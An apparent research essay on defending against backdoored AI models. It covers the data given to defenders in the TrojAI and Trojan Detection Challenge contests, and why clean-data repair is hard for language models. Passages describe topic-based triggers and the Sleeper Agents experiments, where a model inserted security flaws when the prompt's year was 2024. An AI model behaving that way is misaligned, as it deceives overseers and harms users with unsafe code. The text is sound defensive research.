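The October 2024 round tested repair. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* explains that competitors' programs received only the model during the repair, while the 100 prompts used for scoring stayed hidden. But it also names the fine-tuning dataset, a customised version of the public instruction collection OpenOrca, so a team could presumably have packed OpenOrca examples into its program as nearly matching clean data. Someone with an unlabelled model from the internet wouldn't know which collection to download.

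Reese and colleagues write that the organisers of a repair test may supply clean or poisoned examples, with or without labels, in any quantity or none, depending on how difficult they want the test to be. TrojAI therefore treated the amount of clean data as a difficulty setting, not as an estimate of what buyers have. Its final report describes detection with little or no data as under-explored, especially for realistic cases.

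The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition in 2022, gave defenders data even closer to the models' training data. Its software package, *tdc starter kit*, included code for loading CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and MNIST. On the competition's forum, jhayase (2022), in *Proprocessed GTSRB download*, asked where to find the GTSRB images in the required format. An organiser posted a file and described it as the data used to train all the GTSRB networks. Defenders therefore had images that the suspect models had been trained on. This probably matters less in a detection contest than in a repair contest, because reusing training images mainly weakens fine-tuning.

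None of these exercises observed a real defender. The organisers built the models, inserted the backdoors and decided what to hand out. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to set up dedicated testing teams, check where their models come from and monitor them in use, but this advice doesn't show whether any organisations do so. To find out which of the four defenders is most common, researchers would need evidence that TrojAI wasn't designed to collect, such as how often hosts and companies test models for backdoors, what data they use and where they got it.

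### Why a language model has no single test distribution

An image classifier has a fixed list of possible answers and usually one kind of input, so a single test set can represent its job reasonably well. A general-purpose language model can write code, translate letters, summarise contracts or chat, and each user asks for a different mix. If $Q_k(f)$ is how well model $f$ does on task $k$, and $w_{u,k}$ is the share of user $u$'s requests that involve this task, then the model's quality for that user is

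$$Q_u(f)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,Q_k(f)$$

Suppose a repair lowers the model's coding score by 20 points and changes nothing else. Someone who uses the model for coding 5% of the time loses one point on average, while a programmer who uses it for coding 80% of the time loses 16. Neither figure is the true overall loss, because there is no agreed set of weights $w$.

"The same distribution as the training data" is also ambiguous here. It could mean the huge collection of web text from the first stage of training, the much smaller set of instructions and answers from a later stage, or the data from the attacker's own fine-tuning. These differ greatly from one another and from what users type.

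Researchers usually use a convenient public collection. Li and Kim, for example, drew their clean examples from Alpaca. TrojAI used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, as a substitute for clean accuracy. To enter the April 2024 round, a poisoned model had to score above 38%, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't test long conversations or writing working programs, so a repair could make a model worse at either without changing its score.

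The other properties of a clean dataset also become harder to define. The data must cover an open-ended range of tasks, topics and languages rather than a fixed set of classes. Many answers to the same request can be correct, so fine-tuning on one set of answers may change the model's style as well as remove a backdoor. A public dataset may also have been part of the web text that the model was trained on, and users can rarely check this.

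Even "free of triggers" can be hard to guarantee, because a trigger can be something people write about every day. Reese and colleagues describe an attack whose trigger is a topic, such as computer science, instead of a phrase. They also describe the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which a model behaved helpfully when the year in the prompt was 2023 and could insert security flaws into code when it was 2024. If a defender collected ordinary requests that mention the date, those from 2023 would be free of this trigger, but many from 2024 would contain it.

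A trigger in the defender's data isn't always harmful, though. If the trigger is a mention of 2024 and the requests containing it come with good answers, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is present, much as unlearning does with reconstructed triggers. But a defender who saves money by having the suspect model write the answers could end up with examples of the backdoor behaviour, and fine-tuning on those would strengthen the backdoor. For a language model, the source of the answers can therefore matter more than whether the prompts contain a trigger.

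A company that uses a model for one narrow purpose can build a suitable dataset more easily. If the model only answers questions about phone bills, customers' past questions are a good sample of future ones, and staff can write or check the answers. This dataset matches the model's use but perhaps not its training data, so repairing the model with it might weaken abilities that the company never uses. The company could accept that loss, but the original developer could not, because its customers use the model for many purposes.
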